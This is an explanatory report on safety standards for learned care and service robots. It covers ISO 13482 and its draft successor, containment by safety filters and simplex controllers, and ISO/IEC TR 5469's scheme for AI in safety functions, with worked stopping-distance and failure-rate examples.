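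A robot that stopped for everyone within two metres would hardly ever get down a busy corridor. The application guide therefore allows ways of reaching a safe state other than a protective stop, and lets a robot adjust its speed to the distance and speed of obstacles. If the tray robot slowed to 0.4 metres a second, it would need a stop space of only 1.12 metres.

A person may also appear inside the stop space. If someone stepped out of a doorway one metre ahead and walked towards the robot at the same 1.6 metres a second, the robot would still be moving at about 0.57 metres a second when they met. Clause 4.2 tells manufacturers to consider such surprises, including people or animals jumping in front of the robot. For these cases, the designer also has to limit the contact force.

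The maximum space also takes into account only the size of the robot's load, not how dangerous it is. A kitchen knife adds its length to the robot's reach, just as a wooden spoon does. The manufacturer has to consider the knife's danger separately, when identifying hazards.

### What to do about wrong decisions

Clause 4.2 requires manufacturers to identify the hazards of each robot design. They must particularly consider the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and the hazards that wrong decisions could cause. The clause uses "shall", which in ISO standards marks a requirement rather than a recommendation. It also lists differences in people's knowledge and physical condition, unexpected floor surfaces, and uncertainty about the objects a servant robot must handle.

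ISO 13482 also lists "normal but unexpected movement" separately from "unintended movement". An example of the first is a robot that turns towards the kitchen as programmed, which may startle someone who expected it to go straight on. An example of the second is a robot that starts up because a relay has stuck. A learned controller's mistake, such as taking away Mrs Ito's tea, fits neither description well.

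Clause 5.12 covers "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to the British edition of the standard, says the manufacturer must make wrong decisions less likely and minimise the risk that a wrong decision hurts someone. In BSI's examples, a person carrier robot should check that its passenger is properly seated before it moves off, and should stop only where the passenger can safely get off.

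The two remedies can reduce falls by the same amount. Suppose a person carrier sets off twenty times a day and wrongly classifies its passenger as seated once in a thousand starts. If one in fifty of those errors throws the passenger off, there will be one fall about every seven years. The manufacturer could fit a better seat sensor that makes the error ten times rarer, or program a gentler start that makes a fall ten times less likely when the error occurs. Either change would reduce falls to one about every seventy years.

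A manufacturer has to know how often the robot judges wrongly to claim the benefit of the better sensor, but not to limit the effect of mistakes. An engineer can measure this error rate for a seat sensor by testing it thousands of times, because there is only one question, with two possible answers. If the robot starts so gently that even a standing passenger keeps their balance, it matters little how often it is wrong about the seat. Much of the later disagreement about learned robots concerns which of these remedies can still work when a robot makes many kinds of decision.

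Both of BSI's examples are also decisions that the manufacturer can fully specify in advance. In one, a passenger must sit before the robot moves, and the robot only has to check that the passenger is seated. Deciding whether a confused resident really wants her dinner taken away is a different kind of problem, because an engineer would first have to establish the right answer.

For each hazard in the standard, the measures follow the order of ISO 12100, but the application guide allows manufacturers to choose other measures if they are appropriate. The guide also makes the manufacturer fully responsible for what the robot does on its own. ISO reasons that the autonomy of personal care robots is "still considerably low" and often limited to simple decisions. Neither the robot nor a user who follows the instructions is responsible for harm from the robot's decisions. The manufacturer must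 judge carefully which decisions it can leave to the robot.

This rule is sensible, but the reason given for it may not last. If manufacturers are fully responsible because robots decide so little, it is unclear who should be responsible once robots decide a lot. The guide predicts that autonomy will grow and says the clause on autonomous decisions is likely to become longer in future editions.

### The guide's home robot

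The application guide includes worked examples of risk assessment, the most ambitious of which concerns a robot that fetches things for elderly people at home. The robot is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 150 kilograms and travels at up to 1 metre a second. Its single arm has a three-fingered gripper and can lift 2 kilograms. On a spoken command or the press of a button, it moves between rooms and finds, grasps and delivers objects without help. It can also pour drinks and take things to "an appropriate place", for example by returning a dirty cup to the kitchen or a book to the bookshelf.

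That is more than simple autonomy, even though the guide calls the autonomy of such robots low. The guide also restricts how the robot may be used. The floor has to be flat, with no steps and no slopes of 5 degrees or more, and the robot may handle only non-hazardous objects, which rules out knives and anything very hot or burning. ISO explains that these limits were added during the assessment to exclude other hazards and make the remaining work easier.

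This is a normal use of the method, and it could work for an older robot. If a robot can grasp only objects that programmers have entered in its database, the manufacturer can leave knives out. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may be able to pick up almost anything its gripper can hold. Either the robot then has to recognise a knife, or its user has to remember never to ask for one. The limit in the manual therefore depends on the judgement of the robot or of an elderly person who may not have read the manual.

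The guide classes this robot as high-risk because it has an arm and is neither small nor light. The 2014 edition recommends performance levels for typical safety functions, with separate recommendations for the high-risk and low-risk versions of each robot type. The guide sorts its example robots by physical properties such as size, weight, speed and force, not by how much they decide for themselves. Manufacturers still have to consider wrong decisions when they assess individual hazards.

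The recommended levels are not binding in the 2014 edition. A manufacturer's risk assessment may lead to a higher or lower level. A manufacturer that uses a lower level should have substantial reasons and document them for later review. The manufacturer also decides how much risk is acceptable, normally with a justification.

### What the 2024 draft changes

ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020, according to its catalogue, but work on a second edition began the following year. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft sent out for voting that August, covers service robots in both personal and professional use, including stationary ones. With this wider scope, a robot no longer has to directly improve someone's quality of life to fall under the standard. The final version may still differ, since DIN's *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body, lists a final draft as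 the next planned document.

The draft's scope is narrower than the 2014 edition's in other respects. It drops the clauses on person carriers and excludes cleaning robots, lawn mowers and driverless industrial trucks that have their own standards. It contains no requirements for robots in road traffic. It also focuses on the safety of people, whereas the 2014 edition included pets and property where appropriate.

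A new clause on cybersecurity and data privacy extends the standard beyond faults and accidents, because an intruder who takes control of a robot could make it do things its manufacturer never intended. Another new clause covers robots that use lifts. The standard also now has requirements for moving a robot in an emergency, which are useful because a robot that has correctly made a protective stop may be blocking a fire exit.

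The biggest change for engineers is probably Annex C, which sets the required performance of safety functions. The annex is normative, so a manufacturer has to follow it to claim that a robot meets the standard. Manufacturers will have less freedom to argue that a stop function can be less reliable than usual.

The clause on autonomous decisions remains in the draft as clause 4.12 and is still about a page long. Like the clauses on most other hazards, it keeps the order of ISO 12100 and adds a part on verification and validation. The expansion that the application guide predicted had not happened by 2024. The new part may still matter a good deal. Verifying a decision is harder than checking a braking distance with a tape measure, because the laboratory needs a set of situations and an agreed right answer for each.

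### The seven assumptions

ISO does not list the assumptions behind the standard. The seven below are inferences from the definitions, the clauses and the application guide, and another reader might divide them differently. Most come with a qualification in the text, which suggests that the drafters knew where they were simplifying.

1. *The manufacturer knows the robot's tasks.* The definitions of both autonomy and robot refer to "intended tasks". Under clause 4.1, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. Clause 4.2 widens this to foreseeable misuse, and the guide accepts that a robot may have several purposes, provided the manufacturer assesses it for all of them.

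2. *People can list the hazards before the robot is sold.* The introduction describes hazards as "well recognized", and Annex A provides a list of them for each type of robot. The drafters warned in clause 4.2 that nobody should treat the list as complete, so every manufacturer has to look for further hazards. This makes the list longer but does not remove the need to finish it. A hazard that appears for the first time in a customer's kitchen comes too late for the design.

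3. *Limits on speed and force keep harm within bounds.* Clause 3.21 defines a safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a point on the robot may reach without creating an unacceptable risk, and defines the force limit in a similar way. ISO conceded that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain and injury from impacts existed in 2014, and hoped to include better figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women later. That is a doubt about the numbers. The item in clause 4.2 about uncertain objects comes closer to a doubt about the principle, because a robot can hand a toddler a bottle of bleach very slowly and gently.

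4. *The robot can stop safely.* Clause 3.18 defines the protective stop space, and clause 6.2 is devoted to stopping. The guide's allowance for speed control and obstacle avoidance is an important qualification, because it recognises that standing still is not always the best response. A powered suit that simply let go while its wearer was climbing stairs would be dangerous.

5. *Safety functions are separate from the robot's other work, and engineers can calculate their reliability.* Clause 3.10 defines the safety-related part of a control system by its own safety-related inputs and outputs, and clause 6 applies performance levels to it. This is easy to picture for a scanner that cuts power to the motors. It is less clear for obstacle avoidance, which the guide also accepts as a safety function. To avoid an obstacle, a robot has to choose another path, and choosing paths is part of its ordinary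 work.

6. *The robot stays as it was when the manufacturer assessed it.* Clause 3.12 defines validation as confirmation that the robot meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Such a confirmation loses its value if the robot later behaves differently. The guide deals with this in a note: if someone alters the software beyond the limits that the manufacturer specified, whoever is responsible for the alteration has to conduct a new risk assessment. This presupposes that there is a definite alteration, and a person who made it. A controller that kept learning in a customer's home would change a little every day without anyone deciding to alter it.

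7. *People can anticipate what the robot will do.* The guide's risk graph lowers the estimated risk if a person "can notice and has time to evade", and clause 5.14 covers people who are unaware of the robot. Here the qualifications are strongest. The standard is for users of any age and ability, and manufacturers must consider both what people know and how a normal movement might surprise them. Still, a manufacturer that claims someone could step aside has to have some idea of how the robot's next movement will look to them.

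Some of these assumptions support others. Force limits, for example, can compensate for an incomplete list of hazards if the missing hazards involve contact, but they help much less if the missing hazard involves medicine or a hot pan. A manufacturer can also make the hazards easier to list by keeping the tasks few, as in the guide's home robot. A robot can therefore still be reasonably safe if one or two of the seven assumptions fail, depending on which ones.

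### Published criticisms

Fisher and colleagues saw a similar problem in the certification of autonomous systems in general. They found that current approaches often assume a finite set of potential hazards and failures, which people can identify beforehand and which will not change during the system's life. Reducing the risk from each hazard in turn makes sense if those assumptions hold, but nobody can predict every problem in complex surroundings, and a system that learns while in use may develop new behaviour. They warned that keeping these assumptions would stifle the use of autonomous systems in all but the most static environments, and gave domestic assistants with health and social duties as an example that would probably need better regulation.

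Their analysis supports the assumptions that hazards can be listed and that the machine stays unchanged. It does not examine ISO 13482 itself, which they mention as one of many standards, and it does not cover stopping or force limits. They also wrote that most existing standards contain little, if anything, about autonomy and uncertainty. That somewhat understates what ISO 13482 contains, since the first item of its list in clause 4.2 mentions both. But the drafters largely left each manufacturer to work out how uncertain a decision was.

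Fisher and colleagues also observed that rules written for people leave out the obvious things a human operator would never do. Nobody tells a waiter not to serve soup to an empty chair or take a plate from someone who is still eating. When software takes over the work, as in a robot butler, someone has to specify this unwritten knowledge or test for it.

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argued that accidents would be more likely, per robot, in homes, schools, hospitals and shopping malls than in factories. Industrial robots mostly work in places arranged for them, whereas a robot in a shopping mall meets children and other unprepared people in surroundings that keep changing.

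The evidence for this forecast is thin, as they acknowledged. They had difficulty obtaining data on accidents outside industry, and learned only from newspapers that a mall security robot had bruised a child's leg. That robot also shows a gap in the 2014 edition, which covers robots that directly improve people's quality of life. A security robot does this only indirectly for passing shoppers. The draft second edition would fit it better because it includes professional service robots.

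Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or manipulators between 1989 and 2006. In most of them, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect, and only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic operation. They also cite an older analysis which found that people often misread or overlook labels, judge speed and distance poorly, and grow careless after a long time near a dangerous machine without an accident. These findings come from factories, where the machines repeated programmed movements that the workers knew. Hospital visitors have less chance of predicting a robot they have never seen before, particularly if it does something different each time.

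Winfield and colleagues also considered harms other than injury, such as a user coming to believe that a robot cares for them, relying on it too much, or losing privacy and dignity. According to BSI, ISO 13482 does not cover ethical issues. Britain published a separate standard on them, BS 8611, in 2016. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does include hazards from stress, and the draft has a part on mental stress, but stress doesn't quite describe the harm to an old man who stops phoning his daughter because he thinks the robot is enough company.

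Over-reliance can also lead to physical harm. Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who lives alone with an assistance robot whose functions include calling for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders around, apparently aimlessly, having called nobody. A careful manufacturer would list a missed fall as a hazard and test the alarm. But the robot could have stayed within its speed and force limits, with a working protective stop, and still endangered her by failing to call for help.

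## First view: keep learned behaviour inside conventional safety limits

In *ロボット安全に基づいた人工知能安全三方針*, 藤原, 角 and colleagues (2017) proposed three policies for manufacturers that want to use AI in a robot: keep the AI outside the robot's safety functions, use it inside them, or use it in place of a human. Japan AISI took up these policies in its July 2026 guide. Yoshihiro Nakabo, one of the four researchers who proposed them, leads the group that wrote the guide.

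If a learned controller steers the care home's tray robot but a laser scanner stops it, the AI is outside the safety functions. The AI is inside a safety function if a neural network has to recognise a resident in the camera image before the robot stops. AI can also take the place of a human being, and Japan AISI gives the example of a self-driving car. Conventional safety engineering ensures that a car brakes when the driver presses the pedal, but it never covered the driver's decision to press it. Japan AISI thinks safety engineering can hardly deal with software that takes over this decision, so developers would have to make the AI itself more reliable and compare its results with those of human drivers.

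The policies lead to three views of what to do about learned robots: contain the learned behaviour within conventional limits, prove that the learned parts are reliable, or test the robot's judgement. Japan AISI has left it to a later edition to explain how a manufacturer should demonstrate safety under each policy. Containment is the closest to existing practice. Japan AISI points out that, under the principles behind ISO 12100, engineers should already keep the safety-related parts of a machine independent of everything else.

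### The case for a small safety layer

In a contained robot, the learned controller may command any movement. Engineers separately build and check a much smaller layer that sits between the controller and the motors. This layer measures speed, force, position and distance to people, and overrides any command that would break a limit.

Safety engineers like this design mainly because software is hard to check. Leveson (2025), in *Design and Assurance of Control Software*, called software assurance "very expensive and limited in power". She was discussing control software in general, most of which engineers can at least read line by line, whereas nobody can read a network of several billion numbers that way. If engineers can check only a small amount of software thoroughly, they should keep the part that people's safety depends on small.

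*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* makes a similar argument about nuclear power. Software engineers have many techniques for coping with complexity, but they can also "avoid it wherever possible". Canadian regulation, for example, requires nuclear plants to separate their safety systems completely from the systems that run the plant.

Engineers also have long experience designing systems that include people, whose behaviour they cannot verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can prove that a patient in pain will press the button sensibly, and too much morphine can kill, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, for instance by capping the dose. A learned controller puts engineers in much the same position,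 because they cannot verify its behaviour either.

池田's *サービス･介護分野で人と協働するロボットの安全評価* lists three ways the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, let a robot work near people. The manufacturer could limit the robot's force and power, monitor its speed and distance from people, or check that it stayed still. An earlier rule of thumb limited force to 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram child, or power to 80 watts.

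Standards writers have so far built on these methods. ISO revised the industrial standard in 2025, and *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, 2025) lists more explicit requirements for safety functions as a main change. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group, said that because automation is advancing so quickly, "we need safety standards that keep pace". In *人工知能(AI)と安全* (2019), Yoshinobu Sato, who works on the revision of IEC 61508, proposed multiple layers of protection for machines that contain AI and used a care robot as one example. Japan AISI reports that an ISO and IEC group is preparing guidance on using conventional technology to compensate for AI malfunctions.

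Containment relies heavily on three of the seven assumptions behind ISO 13482: physical limits bound the harm, the robot can stop safely, and safety functions are separate and calculable. It does not require the manufacturer to know every task, because the same speed limit applies to all of them. The learned controller can also change after the sale, as long as the safety layer stays the same.

### A simple controller beside a complex one

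The best-known version of this design comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha's work at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early source. Sha described the design again in a 2001 paper and later explained it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct, and a fast one that is too complicated to prove. They can run the fast program under a time limit and prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A short program then checks whether the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. Sha notes that this system is "provably correct for all possible new sorting components", including a person sorting by hand.

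A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list. No simple program can work out whether the tray robot should take Mrs Ito's tea. Sha's solution is to check only whether the robot could still recover after carrying out the command:

1. The complex controller outputs its next command.
2. A checking program calculates the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes to the motors.
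4. If not, the checking program rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

For the tray robot, the simple controller could just be a program that brakes. At 0.8 metres a second, with the same reaction time and brakes as before, the robot needs 0.48 metres to stop. Suppose the checking program runs ten times a second, and the learned controller is driving the robot at a wall 0.60 metres away. One more step would leave 0.52 metres, which is enough, so the robot carries it out. The next would leave 0.44 metres, which is too little, so the checking program rejects it and the simple controller brakes, stopping the robot 4 centimetres from the wall.

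The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the older laws can keep it stable.

The most important thing is to have a simple and reliable core. The usual alternative is to build several complex programs and hope they do not share the same errors. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's 2001 paper, Foo explains that splitting the development effort this way can raise or lower reliability. For a robot, this suggests that a second learned model to check the first may be less useful than a good brake.

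Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the engineers have assumed could occur. The second property is easy to overlook when a large neural network shares a computer with the safety software. If the network used so much computing power that the braking program ran half a second late, the tray robot would travel another 40 centimetres and hit the wall.

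The design also needs a simple controller that can always make the machine safe. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a humanoid halfway down a staircase may have no equally simple option.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Sha's checking program either accepts a command or hands control to the backup. A safety filter can instead alter the command slightly. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

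d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot starts at a safe value *h*₀, then *h* after *t* seconds is at least *h*₀e^(−α*t*), which is always above zero. So a robot that starts safe stays safe, provided that *h* describes the real situation and the motors do what the filter commands.

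Many commands may satisfy the inequality. The filter selects the one closest to the learned controller's original command, *u*₀, by minimising |*u* − *u*₀|², where *u* is the altered command.

Suppose the tray robot must stay at least half a metre from anything solid. Then *h* is the distance minus 0.5 metres. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach a chair at no more than *h* metres a second. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the limit is *h* − 1.6 metres a second. The table shows the result when the learned controller constantly commands 0.8 metres a second forwards, the robot's top speed in either direction.

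| Distance | Command with a chair ahead | Command with a person approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m | 0.8 m/s, unchanged | 0.8 m/s, unchanged |
| 2.1 m | 0.8 m/s, unchanged | Stop |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 m/s, unchanged | Reverse at 0.8 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | No permitted command |
| 0.5 m | Stop | No permitted command |

The filter works well with the chair, slowing the robot smoothly and never braking harder than 0.8 metres per second squared. With the person, the filter has no permitted command left at 1.3 metres, because the robot cannot back away as fast as people walk. The mathematics guarantees safety only if a permitted command exists. The person would probably stop too, but the filter cannot guarantee that.

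A filter can also let a robot slide past an obstacle. If the robot is moving towards a chair at 0.5 metres a second and sideways at 0.3, and the limit towards the chair is 0.2, the filter slows only the motion towards the chair. The robot keeps moving sideways and may get around it. But if the goal is directly behind the chair and the learned controller keeps steering straight ahead, the robot will stop in front of the chair and stay there.

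Robot arms need a more complicated *h*, because every point on the arm can hit something. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built such a filter at the California Institute of Technology. Depth cameras mark which small cells of the space around the arm are occupied. A program then computes *h* for the free space by solving Poisson's equation, which also describes the temperature in an evenly heated room where every obstacle's surface is kept at zero degrees. Like that temperature, *h* is zero at the obstacles and rises smoothly with distance from them. The filter applies the inequality to many points on the arm and adjusts its joint speeds. Once the gripper picks something up, the program adds points around the object, so the filter protects a held bottle as it does the arm.

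The filter also runs faster than the learned controller. If someone reaches across the table while the arm is partway through a sequence of movements, the filter can react before the controller processes new images.

### What happened when researchers added filters

Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles in the robot's way. The learned controller was π0.5, a popular vision-language-action model. The filter raised the share of runs without collisions from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. The robot also completed more tasks, presumably because collisions often ruin a task. Earlier filters for such models had mostly protected only the gripper, and only from stationary obstacles.

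This is strong evidence that containment can work without retraining the model. But the robot still hit something in about one run in eleven, despite the filter's mathematical proof, which assumes that the cameras never underestimate an obstacle's size and that the arm follows its commands closely. Collision rates would be different in a real kitchen, since SafeLIBERO positions obstacles to cause collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm while people interfered with its work, and reported that it protected the whole arm in real time.

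Other experiments found a larger drop in task success. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) put a filter around π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.5, in two tabletop tasks where an obstacle blocked the shortest path to the goal. The filter kept the arm safe with every training method, but success recovered only when the researchers trained the models on a broader range of demonstrations. A likely reason is that the filter pushes the arm into positions that the original demonstrations never covered, so the model hasn't learned how to continue from them.

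The containment layer may therefore not be quite as independent of training as it is in theory. Safety did not depend on the new demonstrations, but a manufacturer that skipped them would have a robot that fails at its job. The experiment was also small, with twenty runs per condition. Even with no collisions in twenty runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

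Some researchers train the filter itself, which lets them cover rules that are hard to write as a formula. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how such filters fail. In grabbing and wiping tasks, the arm tended to jitter in front of an obstacle and never finish. When two obstacles stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. Occasionally it moved the arm out of the camera's view, where the filter worked less well. In a block-stacking task, the filter reliably kept the blocks in the right order, but it was not designed to prevent collisions there, and the arm often hit the stack. Training the filter also removes much of the original advantage, because engineers now have to check a second neural network.

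*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) raises a related problem. It presents a filter that reads part of π0.5's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of its input affect the output most. This saves computing time because the filter reuses the model's computation. But the filter now takes information from the software it is supposed to guard against, so a single misreading of the scene could mislead both. This would be hard to reconcile with Sha's requirement that faults in the complex part not corrupt the simple one.

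The same experiment used moving obstacles, which crossed part of the scene in 1.5 seconds and then stopped. The researchers made the obstacles slower than the arm so that a competent filter should succeed. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it leaves out the hard case in the table above, where a person moves faster than the robot, as a toddler's hand easily can.

None of these tests comes close to showing the reliability that engineers expect of a protective stop. At performance level d, a stop function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, which a few hundred short runs cannot demonstrate. The software is also large, since Wilkinson and colleagues' filter needs several cameras and repeatedly solves an equation over a whole grid of cells. A manufacturer could get around this by using the filter to help the robot work smoothly around obstacles, with a conventional scanner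 and brake underneath to stop it if the filter failed.

Stopping might also be less disruptive than it seems if a person can help. *ロボティクスSWG活動報告* (Nakabo, 2026) describes tests of small delivery robots in which one robot steered around a traffic cone by itself, while another stopped and alerted a remote operator, who steered it past. The testers noticed no particular difference between the two. However, the cone was a simple obstacle, and a family at home does not have an operator on call.

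### What the layer can sense and what it treats as dangerous

The main objection to containment is that the layer can prevent only dangers that it can sense and its designers have described. Japan AISI warns that backlight, reflections and objects in the way can hide a person from the sensors. Suppose a learned controller sends ten dangerous commands a day, and the sensors miss the person one time in a thousand. On average, one dangerous command would get through every hundred days. If the relays and brakes meet level d, they should fail dangerously at most once in 114 years, so almost all the remaining risk would come from the sensors.

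Supporters can reasonably reply that if a robot only needs to keep away from people, the layer does not have to recognise them, because it can treat everything solid as a person. Wilkinson and colleagues' program is also conservative. When it uses larger cells to save time, it marks a large cell as occupied if any small cell inside it is occupied. The drawback is that the robot sometimes stops for a curtain or a cardboard box.

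The reply works less well for robots that have to touch people. A robot that helps Mrs Ito out of her chair cannot treat her as an obstacle, and one that pushes a chair aside must not push a resident aside. The safety layer would then have to tell people from furniture, usually with a neural network, and engineers would have to certify that the network is reliable.

The other half of the objection is that physical limits miss some harms. A filter that keeps an arm half a metre from everyone does not prevent a robot from bringing someone the wrong medicine. In Japan AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* (2026), Nakabo, who supports conventional safety engineering, listed psychological and social risks that it cannot handle, including a café robot recommending alcohol to a child.

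Even physical dangers can be hard to describe in advance. *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), a report from an AIST workshop on AI that does housework, cooking and care, noted that nobody has yet compiled a list of what such a robot must not do. A plate, for example, is harmless until it breaks and leaves a sharp edge. A filter that computes distances from an object's shape would treat the plate and the shard alike.

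The workshop group still recommended a form of containment, which meant finding out how much a robot can do safely and building it to do only that. A manufacturer could, for example, sell a robot that clears plastic dishes but never touches glass or knives. This would deal with many of the missing dangers, although the robot might need a way to recognise glass. The group acknowledged that a robot built this safely could easily be one that nobody wants.

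## Second view: prove that the learned parts are reliable

People who hold the second view point to robots that must tell a resident from an armchair. They think the software that does this will soon have to be part of the safety functions, so engineers should qualify it as they would a brake or a scanner.

Even the tray robot would benefit from such software in a private home. At 0.8 metres a second, it needs 0.48 metres to stop in front of a chair, but 2.08 metres if a person is walking towards it. In a living room four metres square, no point is more than two metres from a wall, so a robot that treated every solid object as an approaching person could never travel at full speed. A map can account for the walls, but not for a recently moved armchair or anyone sitting in it.

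Mistakes in this kind of recognition can be fatal. Japan AISI lists an accident at a South Korean farm produce distribution centre where an industrial robot mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death.

Safety engineers may also come under pressure to use AI. Michael Kindermann heads functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German sensor manufacturer. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) wrote that if he had to defend the use of AI in safety today, people would ask why he had taken that risk. He said that one day he might instead have to explain why he had left out AI that would have prevented an accident. He was not impressed by developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and wanted solid proof that the concept works.

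### How ISO and IEC classify AI in safety functions

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2024. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Because the document is a technical report, it contains no requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts treat even informative IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

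Engineers who follow TR 5469 first determine the AI's role. The table gives examples of how TR 5469's usage levels apply to the tray robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A network recognises a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A network reports that the scanner's window is dirty |
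| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI program writes the code for the stop |
| B2 | Development tool, with no automated decisions | An AI program suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller drives towards people and triggers the stop more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and sufficiently separated from it | Speech software runs on its own computer |

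The technology is then sorted into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can fill the gap with additional tests and safeguards. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no methods in 2024 that would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on can be Class I.

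At level D, the class makes no difference, because conventional safeguards control the risk. The AI may also keep learning after the sale at this level, whereas at all other levels training has to end during development.

The scheme may also be a problem for the first view. ISO and IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. A learned controller that keeps driving at people makes the safety system act more often. If an assessor put the controller at level C and its technology in Class III, the manufacturer would have no recognised way to show that the robot was safe, even with a good brake. Supporters of containment would have to argue that the safety layer separates and controls the learned software well enough for level D.

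André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, researchers at IFA, the German workplace safety institute, criticised the scheme while it was still a draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety and standards, they objected that the classes depend only on compliance with safety standards, not on the features of the technology. Defining the classes this way is somewhat circular, since the experts wrote the report because those standards did not address AI. The usage levels also leave out how dangerous the whole machine is. A network that stops a 150-kilogram robot and one that stops a 5-kilogram robot are both at level A1.

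### The successor and the dispute over training data

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will set out requirements, Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for Part 1, manufacturers are to use it alongside the existing safety standards, which it will not replace.

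The specification was still unfinished in autumn 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026) lists it as a committee draft under development. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Japan AISI's July guide listed Parts 2 and 3 as approved work items, an earlier stage that Part 3 had already passed.

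According to Japan AISI, the specification will set restrictions and additional methods for each AI technique, depending on the usage level. The experts are also discussing limits on using AI as a development tool, for example when generative AI writes the program for a conventional stop function. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions an appendix on how to classify and qualify such tools. The experts had not settled how to ensure that the training data and the training are dependable.

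The training data matter so much because they replace a specification. A programmer who wants the robot to stop for people on the floor writes that requirement down, and a tester checks it. With a neural network, developers instead add pictures of people on the floor to the training data. TR 5469 warns that developers cannot be sure what effect these pictures have, or test that effect separately. Pictures added later for another risk, such as toddlers behind curtains, may also weaken what the network learned about people on the floor. Wrongly labeled training data are another main cause of errors.

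TR 5469 suggests four questions about the data and the network. Does the data include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis? Does it cover all reasonable variations of each situation? Are there enough examples, and are they diverse enough? Does the network give stable results when the input changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant, such as a different lamp?

The question about reasonable variations is probably the hardest. If engineers distinguish six postures, five kinds of lighting, eight kinds of clothing or covering, ten floors and four degrees of obstruction by furniture, there are 9,600 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take about 2.9 million tests. Combinatorial testing that covers only every pair of values could take as few as 80 tests, but it might miss an error that occurs only with a dark blanket, a dark carpet and dim light together. Much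 of what the tests can find therefore depends on how many combinations someone decides are "reasonable".

### Why component failure rates do not describe a network

The fifth assumption behind ISO 13482 is that engineers can calculate how reliable a safety function is. Mariani (2023) notes in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that IEC 61508 uses a probabilistic approach to failure. This works well for a relay, which should fail at roughly the same rate in a kitchen as in a bedroom. Engineers can combine the failure rates of the relay, the scanner and the brake into a failure rate for the whole function.

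Mariani defines failure broadly enough to include a unit that operates differently than required, so a network that misses a person has failed even though nothing in it has broken. But the rate of such failures depends on what is in front of the camera.

Suppose two robots, one in an office and one in a care home, have the same camera, computer and network. The network misses one in a million standing adults, but one in a hundred people who are lying on the floor under a blanket. In the office, perhaps one encounter in 10,000 is with someone lying down like this, so the network misses about two people per million encounters. In the care home, it might be one encounter in a hundred, so the network misses about 101 people per million, or fifty times as many.

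A single failure rate for the network means little without a description of where the network is used. TR 5469 accepts that engineers cannot obtain a hard upper limit on the error rate. They can obtain a statistical limit if the test data resemble what the robot will encounter in use. They can also calculate how often the computer running the network will break down, but such breakdowns are likely to be a small part of the risk.

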